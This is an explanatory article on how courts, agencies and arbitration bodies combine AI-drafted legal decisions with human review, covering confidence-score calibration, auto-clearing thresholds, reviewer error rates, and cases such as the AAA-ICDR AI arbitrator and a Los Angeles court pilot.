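# Human Review of AI Legal Decisions: Confidence Scores, Flagging Rules and Review Priority

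## How AI and human reviewers share legal decisions

Courts, government agencies, arbitration bodies and law firms use AI models to draft or propose legal decisions, and they rely on people to catch the models' mistakes. A legal decision is a determination of someone's rights or duties, such as a judgment, an arbitral award or a ruling on a benefit claim. The term also covers legal classifications, such as marking a document as privileged so that the other side in a lawsuit may not see it. In a hybrid workflow, a model proposes or makes these decisions and people check all or some of its outputs. A reviewer is the person who checks an output and can change it, and may be a judge, official, arbitrator or lawyer, depending on the setting.

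### From case file to binding decision

In an imaginary application for a disability benefit, the applicant sends in a form, medical letters and pay records, which make up the case file. A model processes the file and proposes an outcome, such as a refusal, usually with draft reasons. Software then attaches a confidence score, a number meant to express how likely the output is to be correct. The score's usefulness depends on its calibration, meaning how closely confidence matches accuracy. If the scores are well calibrated, about 90% of outputs with a score of 0.9 should be correct.

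The software next compares the score with a threshold and sends any case that scores below it to a reviewer. The agency sets the threshold by weighing reviewers' time against the risk of mistakes. Flagging rules are fixed conditions that send a case to a reviewer whatever its score. For example, an agency might have an official read every refusal, even one with a score of 0.99. A case that clears the threshold and triggers no rule is auto-cleared, meaning the model's output takes effect without a reviewer reading it.

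The other cases wait in a queue, and an applicant with a good claim may go without money in the meantime. Reviewers are usually short of time, so the agency also has to set the review priority, the order in which they read the waiting cases. When a reviewer opens a file, they either accept the proposed outcome or depart from it, which is called an override.

A decision takes legal effect when the agency issues its letter or the judge or arbitrator signs it. Until then it is a draft, and correcting a mistake takes a few minutes of editing. Afterwards, the person who lost has to notice the mistake, and then someone has to appeal or ask for the case to be reopened.

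### Two designs

Few systems include all of these steps. They differ most in whether a person reviews every output or only selected ones. Where a person reviews everything, the model's proposal has no legal force until that person adopts it, though the reviewer may still use a confidence score to decide where to look more closely. Under selective review, some outputs become legally binding without human review, and the share of all cases handled this way is called the coverage.

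People often describe these arrangements as "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". With a human in the loop, the system cannot complete a decision until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person supervises and can step in. Reviewing every output therefore puts a human in the loop for every case, while selective review does so only for the selected cases. The auto-cleared cases have a human on the loop only if someone checks a sample of them and has the power to stop or reverse the system. Neither term indicates how many mistakes the person catches.

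### Four results for a case

Each case can end up in one of four positions, depending on whether the model was right and whether a reviewer saw the output.

| | No reviewer reads it | A reviewer reads it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's output is right** | Correct and auto-cleared: a right decision at little cost | Correct but reviewed: costs time, and the reviewer may wrongly override it |
| **Model's output is wrong** | Escaped error: the wrong decision takes effect | Routed error: the reviewer may or may not correct it |

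Suppose an agency handles 1,000 claims and the model gets 100 of them wrong. The agency auto-clears 800 claims, including 20 that the model got wrong. Coverage is 80%, and the selective risk (the error rate among auto-cleared claims) is 20 in 800, or 2.5%. Reviewers receive the other 200 claims, of which the model got 120 right and 80 wrong.

This workflow has sent 80 of the 100 wrong outputs to human reviewers, who must still recognize and correct them. If the reviewers correct half, the other 40 take effect along with the 20 that escaped review, and 60 applicants receive a wrong decision. If the reviewers correct only one in ten, 92 applicants receive a wrong decision, compared with 100 if there were no reviewers. Wrongly overriding any of the 120 correct outputs would add to either total.

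If reviewers read all 1,000 claims and corrected half of the errors, 50 wrong decisions would still remain. That is ten fewer than under selective review, but reviewers would have to read five times as many files. Selective review gives them more time for each file. If the extra time raised their correction rate from 50% to above 62.5%, selective review would leave fewer wrong decisions than full review. The choice between the designs therefore depends heavily on how often reviewers correct the errors routed to them. One known reason that rate may be low is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong.

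### A person for every award: the AAA-ICDR AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties have a neutral third person decide their dispute privately instead of going to court. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a US nonprofit whose international division is the International Centre for Dispute Resolution (ICDR), runs a hybrid workflow of the first design. In November 2025, it opened its AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone, such as a dispute over who caused a delay. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described the AI arbitrator as the first tool that a major arbitral institution had deployed to generate awards.

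Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), AI-led arbitration is voluntary. If both parties consent, the AI makes a "preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and finalises. If the respondent declines, the case moves to the association's ordinary process. The claimant pays $2,500, and the two sides take turns filing their arguments, evidence and legal authority online. The AI and the arbitrator may consider only those submissions. The software also selects the arbitrator from the association's roster, but a party can object on grounds such as bias and get a replacement.

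The parties are the "first level of human oversight", according to the American Arbitration Association's launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). They review the AI's summaries of their claims, exhibits and legal authority, then its summary of the whole case, which includes a timeline and a list of key issues. They can correct or comment on these summaries, but they never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, according to the Association's *AI Arbitrator* page. So a party can point out a misread invoice or a missing claim, but only the arbitrator can catch a bad inference from a contract that the AI summarised correctly.

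According to the journalist Lauren Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, the arbitrator reads the summaries with the parties' feedback and validates or edits each key issue on a series of screens. The AI then analyzes each issue, the arbitrator adds comments, and the AI drafts an award with reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing. The human arbitrator is "ultimately responsible for detecting and correcting any deficiencies", according to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. The draft cites the record, which should help the arbitrator find errors.

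The award is due only five business days after the deadline for the parties' feedback. Once the arbitrator signs it, the parties have ten business days to request corrections, which are limited to clerical, typographical or calculation errors. A court can enter judgment on the award unless the parties chose a non-binding one at the start. In *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), law professor David Horton says that US courts can overturn awards only on narrow grounds and generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning. In most cases, then, the last real chance to correct a mistake in reasoning is before the arbitrator signs.

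Coverage in this system is zero, so every wrong draft is a routed error and none is an escaped error. Catching those errors depends entirely on how the arbitrator reads. Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator*, a legal commentary on the launch, argued that the safeguard depends on how actively arbitrators scrutinise the underlying case material, and raised the question of how they can do that and still save time. This concern seems right. Feiner notes that without the AI an arbitrator might begin with hundreds of pages of documents. Skipping those pages saves time, but reading them is how an arbitrator would discover that a summary was wrong.

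In July 2026 the American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* listed repairs to two software defects at this point in the process. One had let arbitrators move on to the award amounts before completing the required feedback on key issues, and the other had let the award stage use an incomplete issue analysis. Four known issues remained open. Duplicate emails could go out after an award, the analysis of key issues could fail to generate, the case summary could be missing, and a page of case highlights could wrongly indicate that the claimant had filed no position statement. The association invited users who ran into any of the last three to get in touch so that it could confirm that the arbitrator had everything.

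There are no published figures on how many awards the system has produced or how often arbitrators change its drafts. In a February 2026 interview with The Verge, *The surprising case for AI judges*, Bridget McCormack, then the association's president, said there was one case in the system. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a May report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, stated that the system had produced no awards as of March, partly because both parties have to agree to use it.

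The association has mostly published figures on savings, claiming 20–25% less time and 35–45% less cost. It was already giving the time figure in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed it to early testing. It also projects that cases will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which implies a bigger cut of 40 to 50%, so none of these numbers looks very settled. It has published less about the quality of the drafts. The association told Feiner that human arbitrators disagree with the AI about as often as they would with another human arbitrator, but the article gives no rate. McCormack said that a law professor, John Choi, had tested the system against a human baseline with "excellent" results, which were still unpublished at the time of the interview. Even good results would be evidence only about the drafts, and would not show whether arbitrators notice the bad ones.

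### Draft rulings in court: the Learned Hand pilot

In February 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court began a pilot of an AI clerk from Learned Hand, under a contract worth roughly $314,000, according to CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026). The tool combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Six judges and their research attorneys use it mainly for research, summarising motions and helping to draft tentative rulings, which a judge can still change after hearing from the parties. Learned Hand says it tests the tool for bias and accuracy, but it had published no results when CalMatters reported in May.

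The judge still makes the ruling, but CalMatters reported no set procedure for how the judge must check the draft first. A court spokesperson said the court holds the tool to the same standards as law clerks and research attorneys, including accurate research and sound analysis. The court's executive officer, David Slayton, said there would be an evaluation every quarter but did not specify what it would involve.

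Litigants may learn little about the court's use of AI. The court's policy requires disclosure only when generative AI has written an entire document, so the court apparently would not have to disclose that the tool drafted a ruling if a judge then revised it. The court declined to tell CalMatters whether litigants know it is testing the tool on their cases. Its spokesperson said the testing uses motions that judges have already decided, and that implementation is months or years away. But the contract allows tests on live cases.

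Testing on decided motions is a sensible precaution because a wrong draft harms nobody and can be compared with the real ruling. But it can't show what a busy judge would do with a wrong draft in an open case. One Los Angeles judge, who spoke anonymously, feared that courts would take the AI's output as a reference point and "get stuck to that initial analysis". The stakes could also rise, because the contract permits use on criminal motions to suppress evidence and on requests for relief after conviction. Slayton said, however, that the tool would stay in the civil division until the court's leadership was comfortable with it.

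### What counts as an error

Sorting cases into right and wrong is harder in law than the arithmetic above implies. Some mistakes are easy to spot, such as a citation to a case that doesn't exist, an award that adds up the invoices incorrectly, or a claim left unanswered. Human judges leave claims unanswered too. McCormack recalled that appeal courts in Michigan often failed to rule on one of the issues before them.

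Other questions have no answer that a reviewer could look up. Feiner describes a US insurance dispute that was partly about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom found the dictionaries unhelpful and consulted two chatbots. ChatGPT answered yes, while Google's chatbot listed criteria under which the word would fit. The court then decided the case on other grounds, so if a model had answered "yes", a reviewer would have no ruling to check it against.

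Judges disagree about such questions, and the "right" answer is often only what a later court held, which is an awkward standard for checking decisions. McCormack says the rate at which appeal courts reverse lower courts is "not an insignificant number", but when a losing party can't afford to appeal, no higher court examines the decision. This standard is mostly unavailable for arbitration, because courts seldom look at the reasoning at all.

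Designers have to choose a benchmark for correctness, such as past decisions or the view of a panel of experts, and the choice affects every number in the workflow. If the benchmark is past awards, a model that repeats an arbitrator's past mistake scores as correct. Override rates are also ambiguous, because competent arbitrators can disagree. If two of them would disagree in a fifth of cases, an arbitrator who overrides a fifth of the AI's drafts may be correcting errors or may just have different views. Even a well-calibrated confidence score of 0.9 means only a 90% chance of matching the benchmark.

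## Confidence scores: where they come from and how far they can be trusted

A model's draft ruling does not include an estimate of how likely it is to be correct, so the people who build a hybrid workflow have to produce one. They can use the probability the model assigned to its own words, ask the model how confident it is, or repeat the question and count how often the answers agree. They can also have a second model check the first, or use a model trained to output calibrated probabilities. These methods measure different things, and whether a score is good enough depends partly on how the court or agency plans to use it.

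### Ranking and calibration

An agency whose officials can read 100 files a week needs scores that rank wrong outputs below correct ones, but the exact values hardly matter. If an agency wants at most 5% of its auto-cleared claims to be wrong, it also needs to know what share of outputs with a given score are correct.

The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

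For calibration, the common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Analysts sort outputs into bands by score, take the gap in each band between the average score and the share correct, and average the gaps, giving fuller bands more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of outputs in band $b$, $N$ is the total, acc is the share correct and conf is the average score. The Brier score does without bands. It averages the squared distance between each score $c_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one:

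$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - c_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose an agency runs a model on 100 old claims whose correct outcomes it knows:

| Score | Claims | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.085 (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15). In the top band, each correct claim adds 0.0025 (0.05²) to the Brier sum, while each wrong one adds about 0.90 (0.95²). The Brier score, which is the average over all 100 claims, is 0.166. The AUROC is 0.74.

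If the agency now relabels the three bands 0.90, 0.70 and 0.45, the ECE falls to zero. The AUROC stays at 0.74, because the order of the claims hasn't changed. The agency could also get an ECE of zero by giving every claim a score of 0.75, the model's overall accuracy. That score would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which files to read, with an AUROC of 0.5. For this reason *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE. The Brier score is better (lower) for the relabelled bands, at 0.158, than for the constant score, at 0.188. But it reflects both calibration and the ability to separate right from wrong, so a better Brier score doesn't prove better calibration.

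Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports that temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's raw scores by one fitted constant, fixed the overall calibration of every tested version of an open model called Laya. Poor ranking can't be fixed this way, because adjusting the scores doesn't separate cases that are mixed together in the scoring.

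### Scores from the model that answered

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability as it writes, so software can look up the probability of "refuse" without extra computation. But this measures how likely the wording is, not whether the conclusion is right. If a sound conclusion can be phrased in twenty ways, each phrasing gets only a share of the probability, while a common legal mistake may get a high one. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, explicitly declined to treat token probabilities as confidence. The probabilities can also cluster near 1. When *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) used them as confidence scores, Google's Gemma model had an average confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.79. Many commercial models don't reveal token probabilities, and Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, could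 use them for only one of three models.

Any system can be asked how confident it is in an answer. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, early 2026) tested three consumer chatbots on 60 scenarios in Indian contract law, asking for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 in 31.7% of the scenarios, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. Accuracy was lowest, at 50–70%, on ten questions about specific performance (court orders to carry out a contract), which a 2018 amendment had made the general rule. It was 80–100% on basics such as offer and acceptance. The prompt may have inflated the confidence scores, because it told the chatbots to answer as a senior jurist and give a definitive verdict.

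Newer models can be better calibrated on easier material. According to *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), the stated confidence of the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash was well calibrated on a set of science questions and one of school mathematics. Instructions also affect calibration. Zong and colleagues told GPT-5 mini that it would receive a reward for correct answers, a smaller reward for "I don't know" and a penalty for wrong answers, and added some principles about truthfulness. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on factual questions fell from 0.172 to 0.104. An agency that edits its prompt should therefore measure calibration again.

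Asking a model the same question several times and checking whether its answers agree can catch mistakes it makes only some of the time, but not those it makes every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement with correctness in twelve combinations of model and test. The correlation was always positive but never above 0.6. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a result on hard science questions in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time even when more than 80% of its answers agreed. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports the same pattern on the US law school admission test, where leading models make few mistakes but typically choose the same wrong option five times out of five.

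On contested legal questions, a model's repeated agreement with itself may be very weak evidence that its answer is correct. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, condensed 500 US appeals cases with a dissenting judge into short questions about which party should win. They put each question to three 2024 models 20 times, in identical words and with the randomness setting at zero. Gemini 1.5 gave both answers at least once on 50.4% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Claude 3.5 on 10.6%. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 questions, yet its answers matched the court's decision only 52.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

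### Second models and decision models

A second model can check an answer by questioning it. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend its answers to graduate-level science questions while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged the weakest step. Haiku accepted 77% of the answers without revision, and 84.2% of those were correct, about 30 percentage points more than among the rest. But the checker has to know the subject. On a harder exam, some weaker pairs accepted wrong answers at least as readily as right ones. A checker that knows as little about an obscure pension rule as the model it is checking would probably fail in the same way.

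Decision models, also called System One models, are built to produce the score directly. The company TypeSafe released the first, Jev, in September 2026. A user supplies a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer without writing anything. Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026), in *GLiDE*, explain how their own version works. The model processes the text, question and options together and gives each option $k$ a raw score $z_k$. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

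$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{\ell} e^{z_\ell}}$$

Training rewards the model for assigning high probability to the correct option and for matching the probabilities of "teacher" models, including one that reasoned at length before answering. This is meant to teach the model the teachers' uncertainty as well as their answers.

On a leaderboard with hidden questions, GLiDE had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.0% and Jev 8.0%. But calibration varies widely among systems called "decision models". *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* measured an ECE of 2.6% for one and 26.6% for another, and two others were even worse. The confidence of the system at 26.6% was far too low, averaging 0.51 when its accuracy was 0.78. Calibration on one task also may not carry over to another. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), Jev's probabilities were about right on exam questions but too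 high on descriptions of patients, though there were only 52 of those descriptions. An agency that has checked a model's calibration on disability claims would still need to check it on housing claims.

### When the right authority is missing

A harder test for all of these scores is a question where none of the available answers is correct. For example, a lawyer's search may turn up five plausible cases and miss the one that matters. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, October 2026) tested whether models notice when the correct answer is missing. It used CaseHOLD, a dataset of passages from US court opinions that cite an earlier case and summarise its holding (what that case decided). The dataset blanks out each summary and offers five holdings, including the one the court wrote. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and made it the right answer in 1,670 of the 5,314 items by replacing the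 correct holding with a similar one from another case.

| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% |
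| Mistral Small 2603 | Generative | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Ordinary accuracy would have hidden much of the difference in how models behave when the right answer is missing. On the original task, where the right holding is always on the list, pplx-decider scored 88.1% and Gemini 88.2%, but when the right holding was removed, pplx-decider picked a wrong one far more often than Gemini. Jev made the fewest wrong picks, partly because it chose "none" so often, including on a quarter of the items that had a right answer. The probability pplx-decider gave to "none" separated items with and without a right answer better than Jev's did (AUROC 0.89 against 0.78). A user could make pplx-decider more cautious by lowering the probability at which "none" is chosen.

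Demir asked the generative models for confidence scores in a pilot on 1,000 items, but not in the main study. On items with no correct holding, GPT-6 Luna still picked one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same items. Demir then tried treating every answer with a stated confidence below 0.90 as an abstention. This reduced Luna's wrong picks to about the same level as letting a decision model veto its answers, but Demir doesn't report how many correct picks the cut-off also discarded.

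So even a badly calibrated score contained some usable information about which answers were wrong. But a score of 0.90 from Luna did not mean a 90% chance of being right, so nobody could have chosen the cut-off by reading the scores as probabilities. Finding out which scores the wrong answers receive requires labelled data, here items with known answers. An agency would need its own past files with agreed outcomes, and would have to repeat the analysis after changing the model.

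Demir also tested combinations of models. On items set aside for this test, Gemini alone cited a wrong holding 18.4% of the time. Accepting its answer only when pplx-decider chose the same one, and sending the rest to a person, reduced that to 9.4%. Needless checks, in which an item went to a person although the right holding was on the list, rose from 3.0% to 12.7% of items. In 1,000 items, that means 90 fewer wrong citations for 97 more needless checks, which seems worthwhile if a wrong citation could reach a court. When Demir weighted the two errors equally, a decision model alone did nearly as well as any combination. When a wrong citation counted ten times as much as a needless check, the best policy for most pairs of models sent over half the items to a person and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less. These weights are illustrative, because Demir knew of no measurement of how serious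 each error is in practice.

Many law firms can't send client files to an outside service, so Demir also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate Jev's probabilities. Training lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.504 to 0.025, below Jev's own. But the model still picked a holding in 31.2% of the items where none was correct.

Memorised cases don't seem to explain the results, since replacing the names and citations with invented ones lowered the models' accuracy by at most 5.7 points. However, the study covers one task in US law and mostly low-cost models, with reasoning at or near the minimum. Stronger models with time to reason might abstain more often. Authority can also be missing in ways the study didn't test, such as when a later court has overruled the case.

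### The same question in different words

A confidence score for an answer is less useful if a trivial change of wording would have reversed that answer. Purushothama and colleagues asked 15 models about 138 insurance coverage disputes, wording each question in nine ways. For instance, they swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", or asked whether the customer was *not* covered. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model gave both answers at least once.

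That figure overstates the problem somewhat. Some of the wordings contained double negatives that confuse people too, and most of the models were small or old. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 disputes. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the answers were unanimous only 33% of the time.

More recent tests found smaller but still substantial effects. In *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), rewording the question changed between 13.8% and 23.3% of the answers that smaller open models gave on human rights cases, with 30 cases per model. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) found that typing errors and irrelevant filler also affected OpenAI models' performance on legal questions, and that the same change sometimes pushed two models in opposite directions. An agency can standardise its own question but not the letters that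 applicants write without a lawyer. Decision models have the same weakness, and in *TypedBench* (2026) wording alone moved one commercial model's results by 24 points.

A model's answer should stay the same only when a change to the case is legally irrelevant. Moving a filing date past the deadline, for example, should change the answer. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) therefore tests models with edits that should alter the outcome and edits that should not. An agency could run the same kind of test on old files before relying on a score. It could also submit live cases in two or three wordings and treat differing answers as a warning.

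### Models as graders

A draft judgment has no list of options, so a decision model can't score it directly. Another model can instead grade the draft as an examiner would. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, compared such grades with those of a real examining committee. Three models took the written part of the 2025 exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides public procurement disputes. The committee gave 37 points out of 100 to GPT-4.1, 30 to Claude 4 Sonnet and 8 to the Polish model Bielik; the pass mark was 50. GPT-4o, working from the official criteria and a correct legal analysis, gave them 88, 90 and 85 respectively.

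GPT-4o failed at both calibration and ranking. Its marks were far too high, and it scored the hopeless draft within five points of the best. Its marks differed most from the committee's on the use of legal provisions, where it gave each of the three drafts 28 out of 30 and the committee gave each zero. The committee had also found the texts convincing at first glance.

Newer graders do better. On German case solutions in *BenGER* (2026), the model grader's marks were on average almost identical to the mean of blind human reviewers. But when the benchmark was a single expert, GPT-5.4-mini passed a test for replacing a human grader only on solutions written by people. It failed completely on solutions written by models, which are what a hybrid workflow needs graded.

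Model graders are much more reliable when they have a reference answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model grader that had the official answers agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time and wrongly passed only 0.9% of responses. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes research in which graders without a reference agreed with experts mainly on questions the graders could have answered themselves. A pending case has no official answer, so a model grader may be least reliable on the cases where the drafting model also struggled.

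Human grades are also an unreliable standard. Nagl's survey of the field (*SoK*, 2026) describes 15 German exam scripts, each marked by 15 or 16 people on an 18-point scale. The highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart on average. Nagl found that a marking scheme written for the specific task does the most to increase agreement between model and human grades, and concluded that for exams that count, the evidence supports using models only to assist the examiner. No one has yet tested whether examiners correct a model's grade when it is confident but wrong.

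### Lack of knowledge and unsettled law

Two benefit claims might both score 0.55 for different reasons. For the first, the model has no information about an amendment that plainly settles the matter. For the second, the model has all the relevant law, but two appeal courts have read the same phrase differently and no higher court has chosen between them. A better model, or the same model given the amendment, should score the first claim much higher and leave the second claim's score unchanged.

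*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a hard legal question as one on which competent experts are likely to disagree. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme saw similar disagreement between answers from the same model. They had a legal expert review pairs of answers that found for opposite parties, and the expert judged none of the analyses unsound. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. In one case the issue was whether a limit on commercial speech was "no more extensive than is necessary", and either view was arguable.

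A system can also report high confidence when the law is unsettled. In 2022 India's Supreme Court held that the 2018 contract amendment did not apply to older contracts, but it recalled that judgment in late 2024. John and colleagues argue that a reliable system should flag the resulting uncertainty rather than state a firm rule.

A reviewer can't tell from the score alone which problem it reflects. Instability is a poor guide because Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that the three models were mostly unstable on different questions, which suggests that it comes from quirks of the models more than from the state of the law. A reviewer can check by giving the model the full text of the relevant statutes and rulings and asking again. If the score rises and the answer stays the same, missing knowledge was probably the cause. If several capable models still give different answers, each with sound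 reasons, the law itself may be open. The case then needs someone with the authority to choose between the readings and apply the same one to the next applicant.

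## Thresholds: which cases the model decides alone

An agency with a usable confidence score still has to decide how high the score must be for a case to skip review. A lower threshold saves reviewers' time but lets more wrong outputs take effect.

### Coverage against risk

An agency can measure this trade-off on $N$ old cases whose correct outcomes it knows. At a threshold $t$, let $n(t)$ be the number of cases that score at least $t$, and let $k(t)$ be the number of those that the model got wrong. Coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $r$ are then:

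$$\phi(t) = \frac{n(t)}{N} \qquad\qquad r(t) = \frac{k(t)}{n(t)}$$

The 100 old claims in the section on confidence scores had scores of 0.95, 0.80 or 0.60, so they allow three thresholds:

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Escaped errors | Routed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 10% | 5 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 17.5% | 14 | 11 |
| 0.60 | 100% | 25% | 25 | 0 |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. If the scores were random, the curve would be flat at 25%, the model's overall error rate. If every wrong output scored below every right one, the risk would stay at zero until coverage reached 75%. The area under the curve is a common summary, and lower is better. But the area depends on the model's accuracy as well as on how well the scores separate right outputs from wrong ones.

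Two models with nearly the same accuracy can require different amounts of human review to reach the same target. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. For the model and reviewers together to reach 76% accuracy, people had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 but only 29.6% with Sonnet 5.

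Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *The Craft of Selective Prediction*, had already applied such curves to law, in what they believed was the first systematic study of the subject. They trained five small language models to identify which human rights a state had violated. The largest was the most accurate but was overconfident on the harder versions of the task. Running a model repeatedly with random parts switched off gave the best confidence scores, but it takes more computing. The models are long outdated, but the 2026 audit results also show that accuracy alone doesn't determine how much review a system needs.

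### Weighing a review against an error

The curve shows which combinations of coverage and risk are available. Choosing among them requires weighing the harm from errors against the burden of reviews. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the standard approach to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to answer.

Let $p$ be the probability that an output is right, $C_E$ the cost of a wrong decision and $C_R$ the cost of a review. Auto-clearing the case has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_E$. If reviewers always reach the right answer, sending it to one costs $C_R$. Auto-clearing is therefore at least as cheap when

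$$(1-p)\,C_E \le C_R \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge 1 - \frac{C_R}{C_E}$$

If a review costs $60 and an error costs $1,200, the threshold is 1 − 60/1,200, or 0.95. A claim scored at 0.97 has an expected error cost of $36, so a $60 review isn't worth it. At 0.90 the expected error cost is $120, so the review is worth paying for.

The rule works only if the scores are calibrated. In the table above, claims scored at 0.95 were right only 90% of the time. Auto-clearing those 50 claims would let through five errors costing a total of $6,000, while reviewing them all would cost $3,000.

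The cost of an error should also include the harm to the applicant. An agency that counts only its own spending on appeals will set the threshold too low, especially where few people appeal. The harm may also differ by outcome. If a wrong refusal costs $3,000 and a wrong grant $600, the same $60 review cost gives thresholds of 0.98 for refusals and 0.90 for grants.

### When reviewers miss errors

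Reviewers don't always reach the right answer. Suppose they miss a share $m$ of the wrong outputs they read but never spoil a right one. A review then costs $C_R$ plus the expected cost of a missed error, $(1-p)\,m\,C_E$, and the threshold becomes:

$$p \ge 1 - \frac{C_R}{(1-m)\,C_E}$$

If reviewers miss half of the errors, the threshold in the example falls from 0.95 to 0.90, because each review prevents less harm for the same price. A claim scored at 0.92 has an expected error cost of $96 without review. With review, the agency pays $60 and still expects to lose $48 to errors the reviewers miss, for a total of $108. If reviewers missed 95% of errors, the threshold would fall to zero and no review would be worth its cost.

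If reviewers also wrongly overrode 2% of the correct outputs, the threshold would fall further, to about 0.87. But a lower threshold doesn't mean the model is safer. A claim scored at 0.80 costs $60 under perfect review and $180 under weak review, so an agency with weak review may gain more from improving its reviews than from adjusting its threshold.

A single miss rate for every case is also crude. Researchers who study "learning to defer" design rules that send a case to a person when the person is likely to do better on it, whatever the model's confidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) explains that the output of the whole system is what matters, and that a fixed penalty for declining a case covers only the situation in which the next decision maker's expected loss never varies.

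For example, two claims might both score 0.85, with an expected error cost of $180. The first depends on a doctor's letter, where officials miss only 10% of the model's errors, so review lowers the expected cost to $78. The second depends on a pension formula that is as hard for officials as for the model, and officials miss 90% of the model's errors. Review raises the expected cost to $222, so the claim should go to a specialist if there is one. A rule like this requires records of how reviewers performed on cases with known outcomes.

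An agency could instead train the model to decline hard cases, but *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* found that the apparent advantage of such training came largely from better answers rather than better choices about when to abstain.

Chatrath and colleagues include the reviewers in a formula for the reliability of the whole workflow, meaning the share of final decisions that are right. If $\phi$ is coverage, $a$ is accuracy on auto-cleared cases and $a_h$ is the share of reviewed cases that end with the right decision, then:

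$$\text{Reliability} = \phi\,a + (1-\phi)\,a_h$$

In the opening example of 1,000 claims, coverage was 80%, accuracy on auto-cleared claims was 97.5%, and 80% of the reviewed claims ended correctly. Reliability was therefore 94%. To reach 95%, the agency would need 85% of reviewed claims to end correctly, so reviewers would have to correct 50 of the 80 routed errors instead of 40.

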